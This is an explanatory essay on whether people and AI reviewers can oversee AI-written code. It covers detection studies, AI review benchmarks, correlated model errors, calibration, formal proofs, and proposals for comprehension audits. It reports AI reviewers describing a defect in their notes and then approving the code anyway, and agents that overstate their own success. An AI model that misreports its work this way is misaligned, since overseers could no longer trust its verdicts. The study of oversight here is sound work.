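If people miss a larger share of errors when there are fewer to find, better AI would make human review less useful without making the software worse. For example, if the share of wrong items fell from 20% to 2% and reviewers' detection rate fell from 49% to 27%, about 15 wrong items out of 1,000 would get through instead of 102. Reviewers would still have to read everything, but they would catch only about five errors instead of 98.

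### Names and labels

Reviewers usually know who wrote a change, and this can affect how they judge it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied the supposed author's job title, either Level 1 (the most junior) or Principal, and whether the accompanying message said the author had used AI.

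The engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it came from a junior author, and rated the author as less competent. The differences were small, about 0.15 standard deviations for the code and 0.18 for the author's competence. Senior reviewers showed the same bias as junior ones.

The AI label had no detectable effect on any of the ratings, although earlier studies had found one. In one that Gai and colleagues conducted at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but this came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Nearly all of the Microsoft engineers (98%) used AI to write code, which may be why the label did not affect their ratings. Some may also have overlooked the label, which was a single sentence in the message. Of the engineers who left written feedback,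 12% mentioned AI when told the author had used it, compared with 3% when told the author had not.

Butler and colleagues measured opinions of code rather than errors caught. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the paper doesn't compare how many bugs reviewers found under each label. Neither label changed the number of comments people wrote. So the experiment doesn't show that reviewers overlook more bugs in a senior colleague's code, though that would be a natural next test. This matters more when agents write the code, because a senior engineer may submit an agent's change under their own name. A reviewer could then trust the change because of the engineer's experience, even though that experience had little to do with how it was written.

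The message also described AI as an assistant to a human author, so the result may not apply to changes that an agent wrote and submitted by itself. This may be one reason the result differs from Rahman and colleagues' survey, in which reviewers wanted more explanation for AI-written changes.

### Habits that might help

The best-supported way to catch more errors is to tell reviewers what kind to look for. Reviewers in the 2022 security experiment were randomly assigned instructions, so the instructions almost certainly caused the rise in detection of the logged password from 3% to 46%. A team could ask one reviewer to check only security and another to check only how the code handles unusual inputs. Nobody has shown that this split works better than two general reviews, and it depends on someone guessing which kinds of error are likely.

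Adding a checklist to the instruction to focus on security produced no measurable improvement in that experiment, although checklists are a natural way to make the guess in advance. One group received a list of 22 questions. Another received seven questions that the researchers had tailored to the change, including some that pointed towards both vulnerabilities.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the outdated protection |
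| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with 7 tailored questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, especially from the tailored list. Braz and colleagues review older studies of inspections. In one, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but three others found no significant difference. A checklist may help mainly by reminding people to think about security at all, and a short instruction can do that too.

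Looking for counterexamples makes sense in principle, because a single input on which an assertion fails proves the assertion wrong. Anyone who tried a list with a repeated element on the wrong version of `common` would have found the error. But Kaufman and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that people who used counterexamples were more accurate. They asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for the five functions in the earlier table. In 18 of the 29 cases where someone thought a postcondition was wrong, they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. People rarely tried to break a postcondition that looked right, which is when a counterexample would have been most useful.

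The ten programmers got 39 of their 50 judgements right, while people in the main experiment were right less than 60% of the time on average for the same functions. Having to explain their judgements to someone may have made the ten more careful, but the comparison is only weak evidence of this because they were different people and always had an exact comment to read. Judgements based on intuition were wrong in seven of 12 cases, but that is a small sample, and people may fall back on intuition when a problem is hard.

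Many teams try to keep changes small. Agarwal and colleagues point to research linking how well reviewers detect defects to the size of a change and how widely it is spread through a project. In one statistical model of past reviews, reviewers were less likely to identify a security defect when the change touched more files and directories. This finding is observational, and large changes also tend to be complicated, so size alone may not explain it. Splitting a complicated change into smaller parts might make each part easier to read but hide an error in how they fit together.

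The order of files can also matter, since people read the first ones before they tire. The blog The Shape of Code reanalysed an experiment in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the second-last one. Putting a file first helped about as much as three extra years of Java experience. But both effects were tiny compared with the other differences between reviews, so reordering files is at best a small improvement.

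Reviewers who know the code probably catch more errors. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, typically deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. These are opinions, but they fit the finding that understanding a change is the hardest part of reviewing it. Relevant practice may matter too. In a 2021 security experiment, people who often reviewed code, or who thought about security when writing it, were more likely to find a planted vulnerability, while years of professional experience made no clear difference.

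The evidence for simply adding reviewers is weaker. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have security holes, while files whose reviewers had experience fixing such holes were less likely to. The first result is probably because projects assign more people to code that is already risky, although each reviewer may also take less care if several others are looking.

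A team could test any of these habits on its own code by planting a few errors in changes before review and counting how many its reviewers report. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers missed before the code shipped.

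## Can AI reviewers, specifications and proofs do the checking instead?

AI reviewers and formal proofs can do much of the checking, but not all of it, and people still have to decide what the program should do. The best AI reviewer in a 2026 benchmark found about seven in ten of the bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, but an AI reviewer's approval doesn't show which bugs it missed. A proof can rule out an error for every input, which reading and ordinary testing can't do for most programs.

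### Bugs that people had already found

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, asked whether AI could both write and review code with little human supervision. They built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from the history of 98 open-source projects. The code in each of its 1,000 tasks contains a bug. Human reviewers pointed out half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half got past review and were reported and fixed later.

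The AI agent receives the project as it stood at the time, without being told that there is a bug, and lists its findings in order of severity. It succeeds if at least two of three AI models judge that one of its top five findings describes the known bug.

The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. The detection rate, averaged over both kinds of bug, rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 71.9% with Opus 5 in July.

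These figures are shares of the bugs that people have already found, not of all the bugs in the code. An agent's score is therefore the same whether or not it finds a bug that everyone else missed. If there were one undiscovered bug for every four known ones, and the agent caught 40% of the undiscovered ones, its true detection rate would be about 66% instead of 72%. The undiscovered bugs may well be harder to find, since the agent did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed, but nobody has measured this.

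Yang and colleagues report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. These figures don't show how the agent compares with people, because the same construction fixed the human score at 50%. Human reviewers had caught all of the first half of the bugs and none of the second. The combined score is the average of 100% on the first half and the agent's 64.2% on the second. It is valid only if people would find the same bugs with an AI review in front of them, and they may not. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers towards minor issues, and the developers found no more of the serious ones.

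The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them matches the known bug. The others could be real problems or false alarms that waste the reader's time.

Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. The private code was also certainly absent from the models' training data, while popular open-source projects may have been included.

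Across the leading models, 96% of reviews opened the file with the bug, but only 56% identified it. The agents mostly read and searched, and ran code in just 8% of their steps. Some trusted what the author had written about the code. In one task from the browser-testing tool Selenium, the author described what a condition was supposed to do in both a comment and the description of the change. The condition did something else, and every model approved it.

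Yang and colleagues conclude that AI review without people is justified only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. For other changes, they want a person to make the final decision and pay particular attention to maintainability, where human reviewers did better than agents.

### Wrong code that passes its tests

A harder test for a reviewer is code that passes a benchmark's tests but is still wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three models to review 90 AI-written repairs to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used a stricter set of tests, which they corrected by hand and with AI help, to classify 55 repairs as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the code and run their own tests, and each worked at three effort settings, which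 control how much work a model does before answering.

| Model | Wrong repairs accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct repairs rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 | 1 cent |

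Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong repairs. If one repair in six (17%) is wrong before review, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, then about 9% of the repairs that Opus accepts at high effort would be wrong. That is a real improvement for 12 cents, but a team would still need to check the code.

The 45% probably overstates how often the reviewers were at fault, because they may have been right to accept code that lacked only behavior nobody had asked for. An AI classifier judged that the original problem report clearly required the tested behavior for only 6 of the 55 wrong repairs, and did not require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of those 6 repairs and 17 of those 32. The numbers are small, and the classifier was Opus 5.5 itself, so this doesn't settle the matter.

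In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong repair, the reviewer described the defect in its notes and approved the code anyway. A team that reads only the verdict would miss those descriptions.

Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI review every change before it goes through, and Zhang is a member of the same project. They declare this interest, and the finding that no setting is a strong safeguard does not favor the product. The researchers registered their hypotheses for Opus in advance, but the analyses of the other models and of the reviewers' notes were exploratory.

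AI reviewers can do much better than this on other material, but they can also be far too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark by Mahmud in which 12 models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. To know how its AI reviewer performs, a team has to measure both kinds of error on its own code.

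### When two reviewers miss the same error

A second AI reviewer, like a second human one, helps less if the two tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each misses a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always miss the same ones:

```
share both miss  =  m × m  +  r × m × (1 - m)

m = 0.2, r = 0:      0.04                      =   4%
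m = 0.2, r = 0.5:    0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8    =  12%
m = 0.2, r = 1:      0.04 + 1 × 0.2 × 0.8      =  20%
```

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 40 out of 1,000 errors would get past both. If their misses correlate at 0.5, 120 would, because the second reviewer would miss 60% of the errors that the first one missed.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for two models from the same company. In Shen and colleagues' data, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong repairs and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses had been independent, both models would have accepted about 13 of the repairs. Both accepted 21, which gives a correlation of 0.57. Some of the overlap may come from repairs that were counted as wrong but that both models were right to accept.

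AI reviewers from different companies should make fewer of the same mistakes, since their developers trained them separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, were more likely to give the same wrong answer. But more accurate models were also more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different developers, so mixing companies may help less as models improve.

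In code review, the best evidence for mixing models is weak. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review each change three times and combined the findings, which raised its average detection rate from 57.3% to 60.8%. Combining one review each from Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 59.8%, no better than repeating one model. Two of those three models came from OpenAI, so this was only a partial test. Both methods cost more than three times as much as one review. Asking Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings worked better than either method, detecting about 63%, and cost slightly less than its ordinary review.

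Other results show that models don't share all their weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) asked mostly small, older models whether two programs did the same thing. Some answered yes far too often, and others no. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), reviewers from two model families examined the same change, and each reported problems that the other didn't. But only one reviewer could run code, their budgets differed, and the researchers didn't check how much two runs of the same model would vary.

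None of this evidence favours the common practice of having agents review their own code. A fresh run of the same model may still catch careless mistakes, but it is least likely to catch errors caused by something the model learned wrongly.

### Confidence as a guide to what needs reading

If people can't read all the code, a model's confidence might help them find the parts most likely to be wrong. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, or compute its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the text as it wrote.

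AI agents' stated confidence is usually much too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents inspected finished attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks and estimated the chance that each had succeeded.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 73% | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude | 61% | 27% | 34 points |

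Each gap is wider than the 30-point gap between confidence and results among Strickroth's students. The estimates for successes and failures also overlapped almost completely, so they barely helped tell the two apart. Prompting the inspecting agent to be more adversarial gave the best calibration, but its estimates were still too high.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence was again too high, but it helped rank tasks by how likely they were to succeed. A team can correct such numbers if it records which changes turned out to be wrong, but few organisations do. For example, if changes that the model rates at 90% turn out right 60% of the time, the team can read "90%" as 60%.

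To help a reviewer within a change, confidence estimates have to be about particular lines. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had GPT-4o and a smaller model write functions, then used stronger models to find the smallest repair that made each faulty function pass its tests. They counted the lines changed by the repair as wrong and compared ways of predicting them. One was a probe, a small program trained to estimate correctness from the numbers inside a language model as it processes the code.

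They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good line gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The last column of the table shows what the reported AUCs would mean for a reviewer who can read only a fifth of the lines and starts with the least certain. It assumes that a fifth of all lines are wrong and that the scores for good and wrong lines follow bell curves of equal width.

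| Source of confidence in GPT-4o's code | AUC | Wrong lines the reviewer would reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (lines chosen at random) | 0.50 | 20% |
| GPT-4o's own probabilities | 0.61 | 30% |
| Probe, tested on real projects after training on other kinds of problem | 0.66 | 35% |
| Probe, tested on the kinds of problem it was trained on | 0.76 | 46% |

Even the best of these would leave more than half of the wrong lines unread. On real projects, which are closest to a reviewer's work, the probe was hardly better calibrated than giving every line the same average confidence.

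Newer work improves on the raw probabilities but has similar limits. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested 14 models on code repair. The most useful signal was the probability of the least certain piece of text in a repair, adjusted using past results. One wrong symbol, such as `>` instead of `>=`, can ruin an otherwise good repair, and an average over hundreds of symbols would hide it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) used the internal states of a small open model to predict whether it had completed Python tasks, and raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.71. Outsiders can't apply such methods to a commercial model unless its owner gives them access to its internals.

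Security is a particular worry because insecure code often works. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) examined 36,000 pieces of code from three older or smaller models and found that the models often assigned high confidence to code that an attacker could exploit. Calibration was even worse when the code belonged to a larger project.

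Confidence scores can therefore help a team decide what to read first. They are not yet good enough to justify leaving the rest unread.

### Proof for every input

A formal proof shows that a stated property of a program holds for every input. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program with a precise language for definitions, claims and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules of logic.

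In the proof assistant Lean, the repaired late-fee function and one claim about it look like this:

```lean
def lateFee (days : Int) : Int :=
  max 0 (min (25 * days) 1000)

theorem fee_not_negative (days : Int) : 0 ≤ lateFee days := by
  unfold lateFee
  omega
```

The first part defines the fee for a given number of days late. The second states that the fee is at least zero for any whole number of days. The last two lines tell Lean to replace `lateFee` with its definition and then search for a proof with `omega`, a built-in procedure for arithmetic. The proof uses the fact that the larger of zero and any other number can't be less than zero, so it covers infinitely many values of `days` without testing any of them. The original function has no such proof, because the claim is false for a book returned four days early.

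Proofs about programs with loops also need an invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and that each round keeps true, so it still holds after any number of rounds. In binary search, the invariant is that the target, if it is in the list, lies in the part still to be searched. The proof must also show that this part gets smaller every round. A proof of Meyer's first attempt would fail at that step, because the program could loop forever on a list of two items.

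AI is well suited to writing proofs because nobody has to trust a proof's author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the proof checker will reject every invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is a small program, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Rejecting every invalid proof gives the checker a great advantage over an AI reviewer, which may approve incorrect code or reject correct code.

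### What became cheaper in 2026

Until recently, proofs took so much work to write that only a few critical programs had them. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about two lines of C per person per working day. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed eight times as many lines of proof as of program.

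AI has now written proofs on a far larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean for it in 11 days. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described similar work on ordinary software. Anthropic's researchers and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

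OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved, in about 180 million lines of proofs, that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. In the process, it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

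The proofs covered the compiled instructions that a processor runs. A proof applies only to the version of the program it describes, and one about compiled code has to account for the limited size of a computer's integers, which Bentley's proof of his binary search left out.

But fuzz tests look for crashes, not wrong answers, so proofs derived from them show only that a program doesn't crash. The faulty `is_leap` function never crashes on a whole number, and a proof of this would hold for every year even though the function is wrong about 1900. To prove more than that, someone has to describe the right answers. Claude could also prove that a data-compression program in the Linux kernel follows its published standard, because people had written that standard decades earlier.

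Another way to get a specification is to use a program that people already trust. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents wrote faster versions of existing programs and proved each one equivalent to the original. This approach suits the refactoring that reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey were reluctant to accept without explanation. But an equivalent program keeps every bug in the original, so a faster version of the library's original function would still produce negative fees.

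### Proving the right property

When proofs are easy to produce, the main risk is proving a property that is too weak or is not what people wanted. The table shows which properties hold for three versions of the late-fee function, assuming valid dates.

| Property | Original function | A function that always returns zero | Repaired function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It never crashes | True | True | True |
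| The fee is never above $10 | True | True | True |
| The fee is never below zero | False | True | True |
| The fee is 25 cents for each day late, from zero up to $10 | False | False | True |

A function that never charges anyone satisfies the first three properties. Only the last property, which is almost as long as the program, rules it out. That property doesn't cover days when the library is closed, so even a program with a flawless proof could overcharge borrowers.

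*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this point about a popular example. Boris Cherny had an AI model translate part of Anthropic's software into formal languages, which led to 16 changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show whether the code is correct. They think the hard part has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the late fee example shows that they are right.

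AI can also write specifications, and comparing two of them will expose some mistakes, but not the ones they share. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often two wrong specifications of the same task were wrong in the same way. This happened in 25% of pairs on one set of programming problems and 10% on another. When the models wrote the two specifications in different formal languages, the rates fell to 22% and 6%.

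A person therefore still has to check that the specification matches what people want. The specification is usually shorter than the code, but it can still be hard to judge, as it was for the programmers who accepted half of the wrong postconditions. One simple precaution is to look for an obviously bad program that satisfies the specification, such as the function that always returns zero.

### Rules that are not in the code

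Reviewers can't detect some errors unless they know a rule from outside the program. Suppose an insurer charges $1,200 a year, and its contracts set the daily rate by dividing that by the actual number of days in the year. A program that always divides by 365 would charge $1,203.29 for a full leap year. The code alone doesn't show that this is an error, because another insurer's contracts might require dividing by 365 every year.

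Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested AI reviewers on planted errors of this kind, five times each. Claude had already found five textbook bugs in every review. It also caught the 365-day error all five times, probably because a fixed 365 is a well-known warning sign. But it never noticed that a function estimated interest rates by the wrong method for bond markets. It raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the calculation correct.

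Another experiment used four reviewers on rules from other industries. Amazon's reviewer ran on a Claude model, so the four came from only three model families.

| Planted error | Claude | OpenAI's Codex | Google's Gemini | Amazon Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rule in an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Wrong start of the trading day for gas | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
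| Wrong check on a ship's identity number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| External cause of an injury accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A second model family caught the error in the fuel reserves that Claude missed. Every Claude review wrongly described the swapped values as the official rule. All 20 reviews of the medical coding rule failed, and more reviewers of the same kind would probably have failed too.

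Tests based on the rules caught every error, but this is weak evidence because the tests' author knew which errors to look for. The errors were few and chosen to be difficult, and the models date from early 2026 or before. Newer models may be able to apply more of these published rules, but they can't apply a rule that exists only in one company's contracts unless somebody provides it.

Zietsman also learned by accident how much it helps to provide the rule. In the first version of the second experiment, comments in the code stated the correct conventions, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the comments to make the test difficult. For the insurer, someone who knows the contracts would have to write one sentence saying that premiums depend on the actual number of days in the year. A reviewer could then check the code against that sentence, which could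 also become a test or a property to prove.

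## Does oversight require that someone understands the code?

Whether overseers need to understand the code depends on what they have to do. A team can limit the harm from many ordinary bugs by watching how the software behaves and undoing bad changes, even if nobody has read the code. But people who must diagnose an unfamiliar failure, or vouch for the monitoring meant to catch failures, probably need to understand the relevant code. Both sides of this dispute rely more on argument than on evidence.

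### The theory in the builders' heads

In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the essential part of a program is its builders' "theory" of it, the knowledge that lets them explain what it does, change it and find the cause when it fails. The program's text doesn't contain this theory, so in Naur's view a program dies when the team that holds the theory breaks up. His remedies are to consult the original builders or to discard the text and solve the problem again.

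Ginac (2026) argues in *Epistemological Debt* that neither remedy works for code that an AI generated and nobody worked through. There are no builders to consult. An agent can rewrite the program in minutes, but people learned from rewriting a program because they had to do the thinking themselves.

Newcomers who hand the work to an AI never form a theory of the system. Experienced maintainers have one, but it goes out of date as generated changes arrive. Ginac illustrates the second problem with an engineer who built a payment service's retry handling. To avoid charging a customer twice when a shop resends a failed payment request, the service gives each payment a unique key and ignores any request whose key it has already seen.

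Over six months an AI reworks this code. The engineer reviews and approves every change, and all the tests pass. Then customers start to report duplicate charges. She goes straight to the check she designed, because she knows the old system and that is where the fault would have been, but the check works perfectly. One of the changes had moved the step that creates the key, so each retry now arrives with a new key and looks like a new payment.

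Ginac invented this case as an illustration, but it leads to a testable prediction. Among otherwise similar organisations, those that rely more on AI should take longer to find the cause of unfamiliar failures but should notice them just as quickly. Ginac proposes a study that would measure understanding directly by having maintainers predict the effect of a change or find a planted fault without AI tools. Nobody has run this study. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with an unfamiliar library supports the claim about newcomers, but there is no comparable measurement for experienced maintainers.

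### Losing the skill to step in

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument about automation in general, that it leaves people to watch the machine, and by watching they lose the skills they would need to take over. She also reported a concern that the automated systems of her day worked because former manual operators supervised them. Those systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

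Bainbridge described two generations that came one after the other, so an employer had time to pass the knowledge on. Ginac thinks AI coding removes that interval because experts and newcomers stop working out the code themselves at the same time, even if a junior developer still sits beside a senior one.

The comparison with other automation has limits. Someone who takes over a machine in an emergency may have only minutes to act, while a software team can often restore the previous version first and look for the cause afterwards. The team therefore needs the skill less urgently, but it still needs it eventually, and after some failures there is no previous version to restore. Ginac leaves open whether experienced developers lose skill at all when they delegate, or only lose track of the system.

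### Approval without comprehension

Bodkin and colleagues take the strongest position, arguing that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They start from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, which said that AI systems should copy or improve themselves only if people explicitly approve and take part. If an AI company's staff approve code they don't understand, and that code trains the next model, the company has met those conditions only formally.

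An approval is informative only if the approver would have refused bad code, so someone who clicks "approve" on every change adds no information. But a person can have good reason to refuse code without understanding it. For example, a manager who understands none of a late-fee function could still reject it because a colleague's independent tests failed. Approval without understanding can therefore fairly be called meaningless only when it rests on no other good check.

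Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and others, which found that participation in code review predicted fewer defects after release in three open-source projects. This is useful evidence that review does some good, but it is a correlation from before AI coding, and the study measured participation rather than comprehension.

### How a comprehension audit works

They propose auditing people instead of code. The unit of the audit is a contribution, a meaningful piece of research or development for which some person or team is accountable. One contribution may contain hundreds of commits across many pull requests, or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, no matter how much an AI did.

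1. **Preparation.** Independent auditors with expert knowledge spend time inside the company, learn its systems and follow its work. They choose contributions at random, for their importance, or because there are signs that people paid little attention. They then study the code, the specifications and the history of decisions before they notify anyone.
2. **Questioning.** The team gets short notice, so that it can't learn the material for the occasion, and attends a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The meeting resembles the oral examination of a thesis. Team members may use an AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after the contribution was finished, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.
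3. **Grading.** The team passes, passes on conditions or fails. One critical gap can be enough for a failure.
4. **Halt.** After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed this. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything and force it to roll back affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

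The required depth depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it applies to |
| --- | --- |
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | What goes on inside the AI model, and why it behaves as it does |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models. The team doesn't have to know more about them than the rest of the industry does, and no one person has to know everything. For each important aspect, though, at least one team member must be able to answer questions.

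For the library's late-fee function, an auditor might ask what happens when a book comes back early and why the developer counted days that way. A team that had merged an agent's code because its two tests passed would have trouble answering the first question.

The number of audits a company needs depends on how much it wants to detect. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

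| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter seems a modest number, and it is enough to expose a company where 25% of the work is poorly understood. It is less reassuring when every team passes, because 17 clean audits rule out only failure rates above about 16% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as in the rule of three. If one contribution in 20 would fail, 17 random audits would find none of the failures about 42% of the time.

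### What nobody has tested

No company has carried out a comprehension audit of this kind. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature, and their two worked examples are fictional cases that an AI model drafted and they edited. Nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade, or whether people who speak fluently would score better than people who understand more.

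Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, without the power to halt anything. Two full-time auditors would spend about 1,000 hours on it, or some 45 hours per audit, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours. The auditors would grade separately at first, and the pilot would meet its target for consistency if they agreed at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues admit that the results would be hard to interpret if every team passed. The staff might understand their work well, or the audit might be bad at finding gaps.

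The pilot would also leave open the central question of whether teams with better grades ship fewer serious errors or repair them sooner, even if audits measured comprehension accurately.

Auditors' independence is another difficulty, because there are few leading AI companies and the organisations able to audit them depend on their voluntary cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators deep access, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

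### The case for shipping code that nobody has read

In July 2026, Boris Cherny posted a scale of AI adoption and put Anthropic at step 3, where people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither step includes any check that a person understands the result.

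Bodkin and colleagues mention two efforts to automate AI research without human inspection, a 2026 paper in *Nature* and a startup called Recursive. Both describe making this safe as an unsolved problem.

In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), Cherny's colleague and the director of engineering for Claude Code, describes how their team works today. Claude handles style, finds and fixes bugs, and adds tests. People review code where their expertise matters. Lawyers judge legal risk, and specialists review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a program accepts data or commands from something it doesn't control. Fung expects this division of work to change with each new model.

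By October the team had a more explicit target. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), by Qing Wang with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, the team first built thorough automated review, then began looking for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (merged changes that are later undone). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the result as several layers of automated checks and AI reviews, with human approval depending on risk.

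InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team also says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The team's statement need not contradict Naur. No single person knows all the code in any large project, and the comprehension audits require only that somebody can explain each important part. A team can meet or fail that standard without anyone holding a complete model, so the statement doesn't show whether this team meets it.

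A better reply to Naur is that AI can now supply the theory when somebody needs it. Fung's team used to look for the person who wrote a piece of code, and now it asks Claude first. If Claude can explain any part of the system correctly within minutes, it matters less whether a person already understood it. This approach is weakest when the explanation and the code share a mistake. AI reviewers have approved faulty code because they relied on its author's description, and a person who doesn't know the code has little chance of noticing the mistake.

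### Compilers and managers

People who defend leaving AI-written code unread often compare AI with a compiler. Programmers used to write machine instructions by hand, but now a compiler produces them and hardly anyone reads its output. On this view, AI will write source code and hardly anyone will read that either.

The comparison with compilers fails in three ways. First, a programming language's definition settles what the compiled program must do, while a request in English settles much less. For example, "Charge 25 cents a day" doesn't specify whether to count days when the library is closed, so an agent has to decide, and someone has to find out what it decided.

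People also trust compilers because millions of developers have used the same few for decades and reported the bugs they found. By contrast, AI companies replace their models every few months, and the same model can write different programs for the same request.

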